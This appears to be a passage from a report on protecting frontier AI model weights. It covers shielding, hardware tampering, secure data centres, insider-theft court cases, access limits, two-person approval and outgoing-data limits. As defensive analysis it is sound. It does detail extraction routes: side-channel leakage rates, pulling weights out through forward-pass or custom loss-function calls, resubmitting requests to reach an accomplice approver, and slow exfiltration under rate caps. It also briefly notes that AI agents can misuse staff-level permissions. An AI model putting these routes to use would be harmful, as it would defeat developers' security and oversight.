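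A steel sheet one millimetre thick absorbs almost all radiation at the frequencies of memory chips, so most leakage comes through openings. AI racks need large openings for air, water, power cables and fibres. MIRI suggests leading these through channels with at least two right-angled bends. Power cables are harder to secure because their filters must pass the supply current, and commercial filters also pass some faster signals, up to several kilohertz. If a filter passes 10 kilohertz and the signal is as strong as the noise, each cable can carry 10,000 bits a second. MIRI therefore also suggests jamming with a noise pattern that only the defender knows, so that the defender's sensors can subtract it and detect hidden signals.

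MIRI estimates that the parts would cost between $35,000 and $150,000 for a group of eight racks, or 0.1 to 0.5 per cent of the racks' price. The estimate excludes guards and inspections. The design is based on three weeks of reading, and nobody has built it.

The survey's standard of success also suits inspectors better than a frontier developer. It allows a leak of a few thousand bits a second, which is too slow to steal a large model's weights but fast enough to steal a key, so a developer who copied this design would still have to stop the keys from leaking. The operator in the treaty scenario also loses if inspectors catch it even once, whereas a thief may need only one success.

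RAND's measures against listeners become stricter with each level:

| Level | Main measures added |
|---|---|
| SL3 | Guards or locks at all times, routine sweeps for intruders and unauthorised devices, dedicated machines for weights |
| SL4 | Isolated weight storage with protection against eavesdropping and the simplest emanation attacks, no personal devices near it, a log of everyone who enters |
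| SL5 | Noise injection and time delays, a completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone, rigorous inspection of devices |

Isolation reduces the number of places that need shielding. Banning devices is cheap and useful because most side-channel attacks need a sensor close to the chip, and an ordinary phone contains a radio, a microphone and a camera. Sweeps are meant to find devices that someone has already left behind.

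RAND lists the emanation protection under weight storage. But the attacks on graphics chips relied on measurements taken while the chips were computing, and a storage server handles mostly encrypted files. A developer should therefore protect the accelerators too, which is a much bigger job. RAND's experts disagreed about how much these defences achieve at SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, and others thought nothing could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state.

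### Altered parts, repairs and disposal

Walls do not protect against a listening device that arrives inside the equipment. IAPS warns that attackers could tamper with cables, cooling or power systems, as well as computers, before they are installed. A power supply would be a particularly good place to hide a sensor because all the current a server uses passes through it.

RAND expects even SL1 devices with sensitive access to contain a hardware root of trust, a component that the rest of the machine relies on to check its software. When the machine starts, this component verifies the first program to load, which verifies the next, and so on. This process can detect altered firmware, but finding an extra chip or sensor that leaves the software unchanged requires someone to inspect the hardware.

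MIRI describes several ways to do so. Inspectors can open a server, X-ray its boards and compare the images with those of a part they trust, or take samples apart completely. If a fraction p of the parts has been altered, and the inspection always recognises an altered part, the chance of finding at least one in a random sample of n is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If one board in 100 is altered, inspecting 300 gives a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one. If the attacker has altered one in 10,000, the chance falls to 3 per cent. Sampling therefore works well against widespread tampering but poorly against a spy who knows which board will go where. Destroying a sample of ten complete racks would also cost tens of millions of dollars.

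Tamper-evident enclosures reveal whether someone has interfered with a device since the inspection. In one of MIRI's examples, the manufacturer embeds the electronics in transparent resin filled with reflective particles, and the auditors record the random pattern the particles form. Anyone who opened the device would have to reproduce that pattern to avoid detection. The enclosure does not reveal a component altered before the resin set.

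For SL5, RAND wants all hardware to be made by the developer itself or bought from an extremely reliable supplier. This is hard to do for building equipment and for accelerators, which few companies can make. IAPS recommends that governments identify which important components come from China and move production to more trusted countries. Lisa Thiergart, who co-leads a group of about 40 people working on SL5, thinks this would take too long, and argues in *Security* (Thiergart, 2025) that developers need controls that compensate for parts they cannot fully trust.

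Repairs give outsiders a legitimate reason to bring tools and replacement parts into a protected room. RAND's rule for SL5 puts security before availability, so staff may not connect an outside device to the isolated network, even to fix a critical fault in a running service.

Failed parts can still hold data when they leave the data centre. Drives and flash chips keep their contents without power, and a broken drive may no longer respond to an erase command. If the drive was encrypted, the operator can make its data unreadable by destroying every copy of the key. Otherwise, the operator has to destroy the drive. Ordinary memory loses its contents shortly after the power goes off, and RAND cites a 2008 experiment in which researchers recovered encryption keys from memory chips during this interval. An operator that returns a failed board under warranty loses control over any data left on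 it, so a cautious operator would destroy the board and pay for a replacement.

### RAND's secure inference data centre

All these measures are easier to build into a new facility than to add to an old one. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) proposes secure inference data centres (SIDCs), facilities designed only to run trained models under SL5 protection.

The design divides the facility into strictly separated systems, so that an attacker who takes over one does not automatically reach the others. A system that receives prompts, for example, does not need access to the weights. Data diodes, which are links that carry data in only one direction, connect some of these systems. A simple data diode is an optical fibre with a transmitter at one end and a receiver at the other. It has no equipment for sending data back, so an attacker cannot reverse it with software,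 even with full control of the machines at both ends.

A diode on the incoming link lets prompts reach the model without letting the weights out through that link. But the receiver cannot confirm that a message has arrived, so the sender has to repeat it or add error-correcting data. Answers also need an outgoing link, and a diode there cannot distinguish an answer from one with a piece of the weights hidden in it, so the facility still has to restrict the format and size of its answers.

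RAND therefore also wants formally verified protocols for communication between the zones, which it calls realms. Formal verification proves mathematically that a design has a stated property for every possible input, not just the ones tested. For example, it can prove that no message from outside can make the receiving program run it as code. Such proofs are practical only for small and simple designs. They also cover only what engineers include in the mathematical description, so a verified protocol could still run on a chip that leaks information through its power use.

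To keep the design small enough to verify, RAND starts from what the facility has to do and works down to the circuits, leaving out every feature that it does not need. Comer and Young (2026), in *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers*, describe a similar exercise. Steve Comer works at RAND, and William Young is a consultant. They listed the steps a data centre has to perform, removed as many as possible, and defined how the parts that control the remaining steps should behave and which constraints they must obey. They made five main choices:

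| Topic | Choice | Likely consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Availability | Intermittent, with delays allowed | Users may have to wait for answers |
| Software and connections | Fixed software, no networking | No routine updates or remote maintenance |
| Design | Custom and special-purpose | Less use of standard cloud equipment |
| Materials | Restricted physical inputs | Spare parts need checking or storing in advance |
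| Staff | As few as possible on site | Repairs take longer |

Comer and Young conclude that adding security controls to a general-purpose data centre "has limited upside". RAND's SIDC allows some connections, but it too has fixed software and restricted physical access.

RAND says that SIDCs "can be implemented today using proven technologies", although in 2024 it judged SL5 impossible to achieve. The two statements are compatible if they refer to different kinds of system. In the earlier study, RAND doubted that anyone could use standard products to defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state, and it called for more research on running public services at SL5. The new design avoids much of that problem by removing most of the connections.

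"Proven" applies only to the individual technologies, since RAND recommends that detailed design and prototyping begin now. Nobody has publicly shown that a complete facility works, and RAND's summary of the design gives no price. MIRI's figure of less than 1 per cent covers only the parts for shielding and monitoring, so it is a poor guide to the price of a facility with custom hardware, verified components and permanent guards. For SL3, by contrast, RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) sets out 262 controls that an organisation should be able to introduce step by step within six to twelve months.

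### Can a frontier developer work this way?

Thiergart doubts that the AI industry could work under the usual rules for government secrets. She thinks strict limits on who may know what would have "prohibitive productivity costs", and that few engineers would move to a remote site to work beside the machines. She supports SL5 and wants developers to have the option soon, but in 2025 she still listed whether anyone could run models at that level as an open question.

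RAND accepts much of this objection and proposes limiting SIDCs to national security, emergency response and trial projects, where users may accept delays and old software in return for secrecy. This is convincing for those uses, because a crisis team that asks a few hundred questions a day does not need the capacity or flexibility of a public chat service.

The objection still holds for commercial services. RAND's example limit of 400 kilobytes an hour would allow only about 90 answers of 750 words each hour. A higher limit would serve more customers but also let a thief hide more of the weights in the outgoing data. Companies also update their software constantly, which a facility with fixed software would not allow.

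RAND designed the SIDC for models that have already been trained, and training is a different problem. A long training run needs little outside contact once it has started, so isolation alone might be tolerable, but researchers try new ideas and change their code all the time. Thiergart suggests looking for radically simpler training software, without claiming to know what it would look like.

This limits the value of an SIDC even for the uses that RAND recommends. An SIDC can protect a model only if every other copy has comparable protection or no longer exists. An attacker can steal the weights from a less protected training cluster before they reach the SIDC, or from ordinary data centres if the developer also uses them to offer the model to the public.

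## Who counts as an insider, and what the known cases show

Researchers training a frontier model need to change its code and study its results, so a developer cannot shut out its own staff as it does strangers. US courts have convicted a few engineers of stealing secrets from technology companies, and prosecutors or employers have accused others. These cases mostly concern chip designs, software and conversations. The two best-known leaks of model weights happened after developers had deliberately given copies to people outside the company.

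### Six kinds of insider

The term "insider" covers both people who misuse their authorised access and people whose access others misuse. Their motives differ widely, and some mean no harm.

A thief for gain takes information to sell it, start a company or get a better job. A recruited employee takes it for someone else, in return for money or status or out of loyalty, and a coerced employee does so because of blackmail or threats. The lawyer Artie McConnell explains in *When Trusted Access Becomes A Threat* (2026) that criminal groups look for recruits among disgruntled or recently dismissed workers on LinkedIn and dark-web forums, offer them a share of the proceeds, and often supply malware and technical help.

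Governments recruit employees too. In 2022, a US court found Ahmad Abouammo, a former Twitter employee, guilty of spying for Saudi officials who wanted to unmask critics on the platform. The Straits Times' *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* reports that prosecutors accused a second Twitter employee, Ali Alzabarah, of giving similar help, but he left the country before they could charge him.

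An insider placed by a state already intends to spy when applying for the job. RAND includes this among its attack vectors, and McConnell reports that criminal networks also get operatives hired under false identities. A background check might expose a false identity, but it is much less useful against someone who was honest when hired and was recruited as a spy years later.

A careless employee does not mean to help an attacker but may, for example, leave a copy of a model on another server and forget about it. Contractors and technicians may know little about a model but have better physical access than most of the engineers who built it.

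The authorised recipient is someone outside the company, such as a customer, business partner or academic, who receives a copy of the weights to run on their own machines. The developer has little control over who else can access that copy.

These types overlap, and it is often unclear which one fits a particular person. An engineer who copies files for a company of his own may also be talking to a foreign employer, which may have links to a government. Courts have had to deal with this problem.

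### Stolen passwords and whistleblowers

An outsider who logs in with an employee's stolen password is not an insider, because nobody authorised that person to use the system. The employee is an insider under the second half of the definition, even if they did nothing wrong, because the definition is about access and does not assign blame. The same valid account appears on the company's computers whether its owner or a thief is using it, so limits on what the account can do help in both cases, whereas vetting staff helps only if the owner is dishonest.

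Whistleblowers are harder to classify. A researcher who gives a regulator evidence that the company skipped a safety test uses authorised access for a purpose the employer did not approve. Calling that misuse would extend "insider" to anyone who embarrasses the company. US law gives some protection to people who disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer in order to report a suspected violation of the law.

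It seems more sensible to ask what the person disclosed, to whom, and whether the report required it. Evidence of a skipped test may be a few messages and a table of results, and a regulator would rarely need the weights to assess it. Someone who published the weights in protest would count as an insider even if their motive was sincere, because nobody could undo the release. Monitoring software cannot make this distinction because it records which files a person copied but not why.

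AI agents with staff-level access raise similar problems, because an agent can misuse its permissions or an attacker can trick it into doing so.

### Chip designs from Google and Broadcom

Linwei Ding joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. His job gave him access to confidential information about the hardware and software of Google's AI supercomputers. Between May 2022 and spring 2023, he uploaded files from Google's network to his personal Google Cloud account. The 2025 indictment covered more than 1,000 files, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*, and prosecutors presented evidence of more than 2,000 pages at trial.

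According to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, the files described Google's TPU chips and systems, its GPU systems, and the software that makes thousands of chips work together. They also covered the SmartNIC, a network card Google designed for fast communication inside its supercomputers. The list of stolen secrets does not include model weights, but the designs were valuable because they helped Google compete with Amazon and Microsoft and buy fewer chips from Nvidia.

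Meanwhile, by June 2022, Ding was discussing a job as chief technology officer of a young company in China, and in 2023 he founded his own company there, Zhisuan. According to the indictment, as quoted in Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*, a company document referred to Google's platform of ten thousand chips and said "we just need to replicate and upgrade it".

According to the indictment published by the US Department of Justice, Google used two-factor authentication, kept a database of badge and login records, and had a system that monitored and logged certain data transfers. Yet about eighteen months passed between Ding's first upload and the first time Google is known to have questioned him.

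That happened after he uploaded more files to another personal account on 2 December 2023. TechTarget's *Former Google engineer charged with stealing AI trade secrets* reports that Ding then told an investigator he wanted a record of his own work and had no plans to leave. He signed a statement on 8 December that he had deleted all his copies, and he resigned on 26 December. The Justice Department says he downloaded the stolen files to his own computer less than two weeks before he resigned, which was after he signed the statement.

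Google learned only in the last days of December that Ding had appeared at an investor conference in Beijing as Zhisuan's chief executive. Its security staff then checked the surveillance footage. According to Law360's *Ex-Google Software Engineer Stole AI Secrets, Feds Say* (2024), they found another employee scanning Ding's badge on three days that month, including 8 December, to make it look as though he was at work.

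In January 2026, a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade secret theft. The espionage counts required proof that he intended or knew that his conduct would benefit a foreign government. The Standard's *Ex Google engineers conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* reports that Judge Vince Chhabria threw out those counts in August for lack of such evidence but upheld the theft counts. On the evidence accepted so far, Ding stole for gain rather than as a spy. He had applied to a government talent programme in Shanghai, but only in late 2023, months after the uploads on which prosecutors based the charges.

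On 1 September, Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than twelve months in prison. He thought the standard range of zero to six months was too low for what he called a systematic and brazen theft. Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. In October, the US government sanctioned five Chinese entities tied to him, as Hess (2026) reports in *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*.

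In a similar theft, Peter Kisang Kim, an engineer at the chip maker Broadcom, took trade secrets shortly before he left and consulted them in his next job, at a startup based in China. He pleaded guilty in May 2022, and a judge sentenced him to eight months in prison, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Broadcom Engineer Sentenced To Eight Months In Prison*. Prosecutors have also indicted several people in *United States v. Ghandali*, over another alleged insider scheme involving Google. McConnell notes that someone promptly spotted suspicious activity in that case and reported it to the authorities.

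Neither Kim nor Ding received as much as a year in prison. A sentence that short may deter an engineer with a comfortable career, but it is a small risk for someone who expects to found a company with the stolen designs, and it would matter little to a government that had recruited that person.

### The lawsuit against a former xAI engineer

In 2025, the AI company xAI sued its former engineer Xuechen Li. According to SC Media's *What the recent xAI case taught us about insider risk*, xAI alleges that Li downloaded confidential technology behind its chatbot, Grok, deleted logs to hide what he had done, and moved to a competitor. These are one side's claims in a civil suit, which has a lower standard of proof than a criminal trial.

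The column describes the material as intellectual property that could "save competitors billions in R&D". A company that sues over stolen secrets has reason to value them highly, so this figure may be too high. "Intellectual property" could mean almost anything, from a few pages of notes to the weights themselves.

If true, the allegation about the logs illustrates why logs are of little use against an insider who can edit them, as engineers who run a company's systems often can. Ding, by contrast, left records on Google's network that later let prosecutors reconstruct his uploads from May 2022 onwards.

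### A recorder behind a television at OpenAI

Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi national, became an engineer at OpenAI in July 2025. He had access to its San Francisco offices and some internal tools, but not to the meetings in an executive conference room where managers discussed research, product plans and dealings with governments. The US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026) alleges that he hid an audio recorder in that room on about 28 September 2026. The device was wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into a USB port on the back of a television.

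OpenAI's staff found the recorder two days later. Security cameras had recorded Alfozan near the room on several dates, and inside it on 5 October, looking behind the television. The same day, security staff opened a bag he had left in another room and found a similar recorder, according to CBS News' *FBI arrests OpenAI employee for allegedly planting recording device in company offices*. Federal agents arrested him on 9 October, and OpenAI dismissed him.

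Prosecutors say that Alfozan used an internal AI tool to look up meeting rooms, their calendars and the places where executives met outside partners. If this is accurate, the tool saved him much of the work of choosing a target. Prosecutors also say that someone used a chatbot account linked to his wife to ask how to build and encrypt a recorder.

Investigators later found 540 recordings on one of his devices, including dozens of OpenAI meetings. According to The Straits Times' *Detained ex-OpenAI engineer likely captured secrets on hidden bug, US says* (2026), prosecutors say the OpenAI recordings were made throughout September. The recorder behind the television arrived only at the end of that month, so at least some must have come from another device or an earlier placement. Prosecutors also say that he uploaded some recordings to Dropbox and that his phone contained a photograph of a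 confidential document about a partnership.

Alfozan's motive is disputed. He earned $385,000 a year and had received a $2.2 million equity grant. According to the court filing described in CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office*, a member of the Saudi royal family repeatedly urged him to join an AI project in Saudi Arabia. He allegedly agreed but wanted to wait until his shares vested. When agents arrested him, he had a one-way ticket to Riyadh for a flight three days later. His lawyers replied that he also had a US citizenship interview booked for November.

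In October, prosecutors left open whether he wanted to enrich himself, help a foreign government, or both. A month later they said they were "not aware of any" evidence that he had committed espionage, stolen trade secrets or worked for a foreign government. But they told the court that his computer contained trade-secret material. "There is no spy story that we are talking about right now," said Judge Alex Tse, who ordered his release on a $1 million bond on 24 November.

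Alfozan has pleaded not guilty to the only charge, intercepting oral communications, which carries up to five years in prison. His lawyer expects most or all of the government's concerns to "prove illusory". The Times of Israel's *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ* gives the trial date as 20 January, although the defence plans to ask for a delay.

After the arrest, OpenAI said it had no indications that he had improperly accessed or taken weights, source code or customer data. But compressed audio of an hour-long meeting is only a few megabytes and doesn't have to pass through the systems that hold the weights, so a limit on data leaving those systems would not have affected a recorder in a conference room.

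### Weights that spread after sharing

In February 2023, Meta offered LLaMA, a family of language models with up to 65 billion parameters, to researchers who applied for access. About a week later, someone posted a link to the weights on the forum 4chan, and copies spread quickly over file-sharing networks. Meta had already sent the files to many people, so the leaker apparently did not have to break into the company.

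In January 2024, an anonymous user uploaded a model called Miqu to Hugging Face, the largest website for sharing AI models. Arthur Mensch, the chief executive of the French developer Mistral, then said that an over-enthusiastic employee of an early-access customer had leaked an older Mistral model. The leaked copy was compressed and carried a watermark. A watermark can help a developer identify which recipient leaked a model, but it cannot remove copies that others have downloaded.

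The risk grows with the number of recipients. Suppose that each one has a 1 per cent chance of leaking the weights, independently of the others. With 200 recipients, the chance of at least one leak is

1 − 0.99^200 ≈ 0.87

The 1 per cent is invented for illustration, but any developer that shares weights widely has to trust the least careful recipient.

Both leaks are poor evidence of how well frontier developers protect weights they intend to keep secret. Meta had shared LLaMA on purpose and later published the weights of other Llama models, and Mensch said Mistral had distributed the leaked model quite openly. The leaks do show how little time a developer has to react once a copy is public.

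### Outsiders in staff systems

In 2026, two security companies said they had broken into the internal systems of frontier developers, according to a Reuters report published by The Indian Express.

The first was at OpenAI in July. Hacktron AI says three of its researchers used a model from Anthropic to break into the ChatGPT accounts of several OpenAI employees. From there they reached some internal systems, including the repository that holds most of OpenAI's code. OpenAI thanked the researchers and said it had taken steps to reduce the risk of similar attacks. It also said the repository does not contain all its code or any model weights, and that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict access controls.

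Cathedral Systems announced in late October that it had hacked into Anthropic. It claims to have entered Slack channels where employees discussed sensitive details of models. Anthropic said the data accessed included some business contacts of customers and partners and a set of basic user account records. Neither company mentioned weights. The two accounts do not contradict each other, because Anthropic's list may be incomplete and, in Reuters' report, it neither confirmed nor denied the claim about model details.

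In an earlier case, in 2023, an outsider broke into OpenAI and took similar material, including details about GPT-4, then the company's most advanced model. OpenAI said the intruder had seen only Slack channels open to everyone at the company. That limits what the intruder could have read, but it also means that all staff could read technical details worth stealing.

The Hacktron intrusion fits the case of the stolen password. The OpenAI employees apparently did nothing disloyal, but the attackers could use their access. A dishonest employee with the same permissions could have read the same code without hacking.

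### Warnings from OpenAI's own staff

Five people familiar with the matter told Reuters that OpenAI staff had been raising security concerns with senior managers and the board since before ChatGPT launched in late 2022. Some got the impression that management cared more about keeping up with Google and Anthropic than about security.

Their main complaint was that access to information was too broad. Anyone with access to the main code repository could read technical details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their own work. The repository's size and complexity may once have discouraged intruders, but AI tools can now search through that much material. OpenAI had also kept much of its research documentation on Slack and on GitHub, a website for storing code. Three of the people said the company did not regularly review the security of its internal tools, which employees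 often modified.

In 2023, researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner warned in an internal memo titled "OpenAI is China's leading AI lab" that China could infiltrate the company and study its technology. He sent the memo to some board members after that year's break-in.

OpenAI replied that it is one of the most targeted organisations in the world and that it invests heavily in protection against insiders, criminals and states. It says it has restricted access to sensitive work and now reviews its internal tools regularly. One of Reuters's sources said that in August 2026 the executive in charge of a new security initiative reassigned a quarter of the company's production engineers to it. After Reuters asked for comment, OpenAI announced a further "internal security sprint".

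The sources are anonymous, and people who complained in vain may remember the company's failings better than its improvements. But the intrusions support the central complaint, and OpenAI's reply mostly concerns changes it has made since. Will DePue, a researcher who left in April 2026, blamed competition and wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security". Compartments also limit open discussion, which many AI researchers are used to from universities. OpenAI and Anthropic have tried to preserve this culture because it attracts staff and leads to new ideas.

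### What the cases have in common

Weights appear in the table only where a developer had already shared them.

| Case | Weights | Hardware designs | Conversations | Other material |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ding at Google | Not among the secrets in the verdict | Yes | No | Software for AI supercomputers |
| Kim at Broadcom | Not reported | A chip maker's trade secrets | Not reported | Not reported |
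| Li at xAI (alleged) | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Grok technology |
| Alfozan at OpenAI (alleged) | No indication, according to OpenAI | Not reported | Recorded meetings | Photograph of a confidential document |
| LLaMA, 2023 | Yes | No | No | – |
| Mistral, 2024 | Yes, compressed | No | No | – |
| Intruder at OpenAI, 2023 | Not reported | Not reported | Staff messages | Details about GPT-4 |
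| Hacktron at OpenAI, 2026 | None in the main repository, according to OpenAI | Not reported | Not reported | Source code |
| Cathedral Systems at Anthropic, 2026 | Not reported | Not reported | Staff messages, according to Cathedral | Business contacts and account records |

One possible explanation is that secret weights are harder to steal than designs and conversations, because the files are large and few people need to read them. Designs and conversations may also be more useful to a rival that wants to build its own models. But the table would look much the same if some insiders had stolen weights without anyone noticing.

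Known cases are a biased sample because the public usually hears of a theft only after the insider makes a mistake or otherwise attracts attention. Ding copied files for about a year without any known reaction from Google, then presented his company on stage in Beijing. Nicholas Eftimiades, a former US defence official who studies Chinese economic espionage, told The Wire China that other cases share features of Ding's behaviour, "but not quite as blatantly".

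Known cases can overrepresent clumsy thieves because they are easier to catch. Suppose there are ten clumsy thieves and ten careful ones, and companies catch half of the clumsy ones but only one in twenty of the careful ones. On average, they would catch 5 clumsy thieves and 0.5 careful ones, so about 91 per cent of the known thieves would be clumsy, although clumsy thieves make up only half of the total. Nobody knows the real detection rates, so researchers cannot correct for this bias.

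The leaks of weights came to light because someone wanted the public to have the models, and the intrusions of 2026 became known because security companies announced them. A foreign intelligence service or a competitor would have every reason to keep its copy of the weights private, and would not have announced an intrusion by the same route.

Prosecutors also shape the sample, since they choose whom to investigate and can only charge what they expect to prove. During the first Trump administration, the US government's China Initiative led to mostly failed prosecutions of academics of Chinese origin, which rights groups criticised. The Biden administration ended the programme in 2022 but kept pursuing Chinese economic espionage by other means, and Ding's case was the kind it wanted. If investigators look harder at people with ties to China, they will find more cases among them, however common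 such cases really are. Careless employees rarely appear in court records, because a mistake is usually not a crime.

General statistics on insiders also include only breaches that someone discovered. The SC Media column cites industry reports that attribute 60 per cent of all data breaches to insider threats, but that figure depends heavily on whether the count includes honest mistakes and stolen passwords.

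## Limiting what authorised people can do

Engineers who steal from technology companies usually have permission to use what they take, as several of the known cases show. A developer can respond by limiting what any employee can do with the weights, or by trying to identify dishonest employees. Limits are generally more reliable because they work even if nobody suspects the thief. RAND's experts disagreed about which controls matter most, so any ranking is partly a judgement, but the number of people with access is a sensible place to start.

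### Fewer people with access

At SL2, RAND allows the whole team developing a model to access its weights. From SL3 up, only people with a concrete need get more than ordinary use of the model, and RAND sets a maximum number of people for each kind of access. The last column of this table is based on the assumption that each person has a 1 per cent chance of being corruptible, independently of the others. The 1 per cent is invented, because nobody knows the real figure.

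| Kind of access | Maximum at SL3 | Chance that at least one person is corruptible |
|---|---|---|
| Running any code on the weights, with a limit on output | 100 people | 63 per cent |
| Working directly with the weights on an isolated network | 50 people | 39 per cent |
| Making copies of the weights | 20 people | 18 per cent |

With 1,000 people, the chance of including someone corruptible would be over 99.99 per cent. Even the smaller groups may include one, so people who keep their access also need limits on what they can do with it. RAND wants permissions to expire unless someone renews them, so that an engineer who changes projects does not keep their old access by default.

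RAND's experts disagreed particularly about how large these groups should be. Some insisted that weights cannot be secure unless the number of people falls to the "low tens", while others thought such a cut unnecessary, impractical or unjustified. One drawback of a group of only 20 people is that a spy who learns their names knows exactly whom to approach. At SL5, RAND adds personal protection for people who handle sensitive material.

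### Using weights without copying them

Few employees need to read the weights, so SL3 allows direct read access only for authorised users on an isolated network. Other authorised users must work through software that makes copying difficult.

The most restrictive approach is to let staff use the model only through functions that the security team has checked. Staff who only want answers send text and get text back. Researchers who fine-tune the model get two more functions. One runs the forward pass, which takes the numbers that represent a prompt and returns the last layer's output. The other runs backpropagation, which takes gradients showing how that output should change and returns the corresponding gradients for the inputs. This lets researchers train the model while the weights stay on the server.

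Such functions are easy to get wrong. An engineer could extract a whole model through a function that returns only one weight, by calling it billions of times. RAND also warns against letting users supply their own loss function, the formula that scores how wrong a model's answers are, because an engineer could write one that returns the value of a weight as the score.

Much research needs more freedom than this. RAND suggests letting approved researchers upload any code to a server that holds the weights, as long as the server limits how much data it sends back. Researchers who need unlimited output can work on an isolated network, in a room that no phone or storage device may enter or leave. They can look at every weight there, but can take away only what they remember or write on paper. RAND calls this promising for the most flexible work, although it is expensive and hard to extend to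 many people. Making sure that nobody is carrying a hidden device may also become harder.

A developer still has to copy the weights sometimes, for example to set up a new data centre. RAND wants several people to approve each occasion, including a senior executive such as the chief information security officer, and to fix the number of copies in advance.

### Approval by a second person

Multi-party authorisation also applies to code. At SL3, at least two people must approve any change to sensitive code, such as the program through which staff use the weights. One person can still change the code alone if an emergency option skips this approval or an engineer can edit the files directly.

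The protection depends heavily on who chooses the approver. Suppose 50 employees can approve each other's requests, and each has a 1 per cent chance of being corruptible. If software assigns an approver at random, a dishonest employee gets a corruptible one 1 per cent of the time. If the employee may choose among the other 49, the chance that at least one of them is corruptible is

1 − 0.99^49 ≈ 0.39

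The insider still has to find that person without approaching an honest colleague who reports it, so 39 per cent is the upper limit for free choice under these assumptions. But that is far above 1 per cent, and random assignment takes almost no extra effort.

Both figures assume independence, meaning that one employee's corruption does not change the probability that anyone else is corrupt. Recruitment by a state breaks this assumption, because an intelligence service that has recruited one employee will look for the second it needs. If it succeeds, it can tell the first employee whom to ask, which raises the 39 per cent to 100.

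If an insider has one accomplice among 49 possible reviewers, random assignment would pick the accomplice only about 2 per cent of the time. But if the insider can withdraw a request and submit it again, 34 attempts give an even chance of getting the accomplice at least once. A developer therefore needs to record withdrawn and refused requests and ask about them. Friendship can also link colleagues. One of Linwei Ding's colleagues at Google scanned his badge to make him appear present.

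Careless approvers may be a bigger problem than corrupt ones. If 1 per cent of approvers are corrupt and the honest ones let through one bad request in five without reading it, a randomly assigned approver fails about 21 per cent of the time, and corruption accounts for only 1 of those 21 points. Someone who sees dozens of routine requests a day could easily start approving them unread.

RAND's security level 3 (SL3) requires security staff to review sensitive actions before anyone carries them out. At SL4, changes to the code that controls access to the weights must wait at least 24 hours, so that several people have time to see them and object. The delay also stops an intruder who controls several employees' computers from proposing and approving a change overnight.

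### Limits on outgoing data

If these controls fail, an output-rate limit can still slow the theft. The time needed to copy the weights is

T = S / R

where S is their size and R the highest rate at which data can leave. Two terabytes are 16 trillion bits. At 1 gigabit per second, copying them takes 16,000 seconds, or about 4.4 hours. At 1 megabyte per second, it takes 2 million seconds, or about 23 days.

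The lower rate gives security staff more than three weeks to notice an unexplained transfer, instead of part of a night, but it does not stop a patient thief. The last column of the next table is based on an assumed 10 per cent chance that staff notice the transfer on any one day.

| Limit on outgoing data | Time for 2 terabytes | Time after tenfold compression | Chance of finishing unnoticed, without and with compression |
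|---|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 4.4 hours | 27 minutes | 98 per cent; over 99 per cent |
| 1 megabyte per second | 23 days | 2.3 days | 9 per cent; 78 per cent |
| 5 per cent of the weights per year | 20 years | 2 years | Practically none |
| 400 kilobytes per hour | 570 years | 57 years | Practically none |

Compressing the weights removes most of the protection that a limit of 1 megabyte per second provides. A thief may also need only part of the model. Many large models are partly made up of specialised sections called experts, and RAND warns that a quarter of such a model's weights might be enough to provide dangerous capabilities.

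RAND's own limits are much lower. At SL3, it suggests that a server on which researchers run their own code should release data equal to less than 1 per cent of the weights' size per year. At SL4, it extends the idea to every connection, including those that carry customers' answers, and suggests a limit of 5 per cent. It also moves enforcement into hardware, such as cables with limited bandwidth, so that nobody can raise the limit by changing a setting.

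A limit has to apply to all users combined. RAND also proposes a quota of 1 gigabyte per month for each approved researcher, across perhaps 50 accounts. A thief with one account would need almost 17 years to take a two-terabyte model compressed to 200 gigabytes, but an attacker who controlled all 50 would need four months. The quota also conflicts with RAND's suggested limit of 1 per cent per year, because two researchers using their full allowance would exceed it.

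An output-rate limit protects only large secrets. A key gets out almost at once. Even at 400 kilobytes per hour, a page of source code takes about half a minute to send out, and a 10-megabyte chip specification takes 25 hours. The limit does not stop someone from revealing secrets in conversation or carrying out a drive, and it does not protect copies outside the boundary, such as backups and models on a customer's machines.

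RAND reports a "heated debate" among experts about these limits. Some considered them extremely useful and saw no significant harm to legitimate work, while others thought them ineffective and very disruptive. How disruptive a limit is depends partly on the system. For a two-terabyte model, a limit of 5 per cent of the model's size per year allows about 3.2 kilobytes per second, enough for roughly 2,600 answers of 750 words each hour. That would suit many internal tools but not a popular chatbot. A company can run many copies of its model, each with a separate limit, but a thief with access to several could take a different part of the model from each.

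### What Anthropic introduced in 2025

Anthropic reports using both a second approver and a limit on outgoing data. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a level in its own safety policy, separate from RAND's SL3. It introduced more than 100 new security controls, and its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains the main ones.

At Anthropic, an employee who needs access to the weights must log in with a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval at the time of the request. The permission expires automatically. Anthropic's description does not specify who chooses the approver.

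Anthropic called its limits on outgoing data "preliminary" and published no rate. It expected the limits to become low enough "over time" that even an attacker with extensive access to its systems would find it very difficult to get the weights out before someone noticed. It had evidently not reached that point in May 2025. But the work had already improved its ability to detect and respond to attacks, because engineers first had to find out which data were leaving its systems and why.

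The ASL-3 security standard covered "basic" insiders, whom Anthropic defined as people with neither lasting nor temporary access to systems that process the weights. It excluded insiders working for a state and "sophisticated" insiders. The "sophisticated" category is based on access rather than skill, and includes everyone who has lasting access to those systems or can request temporary access.

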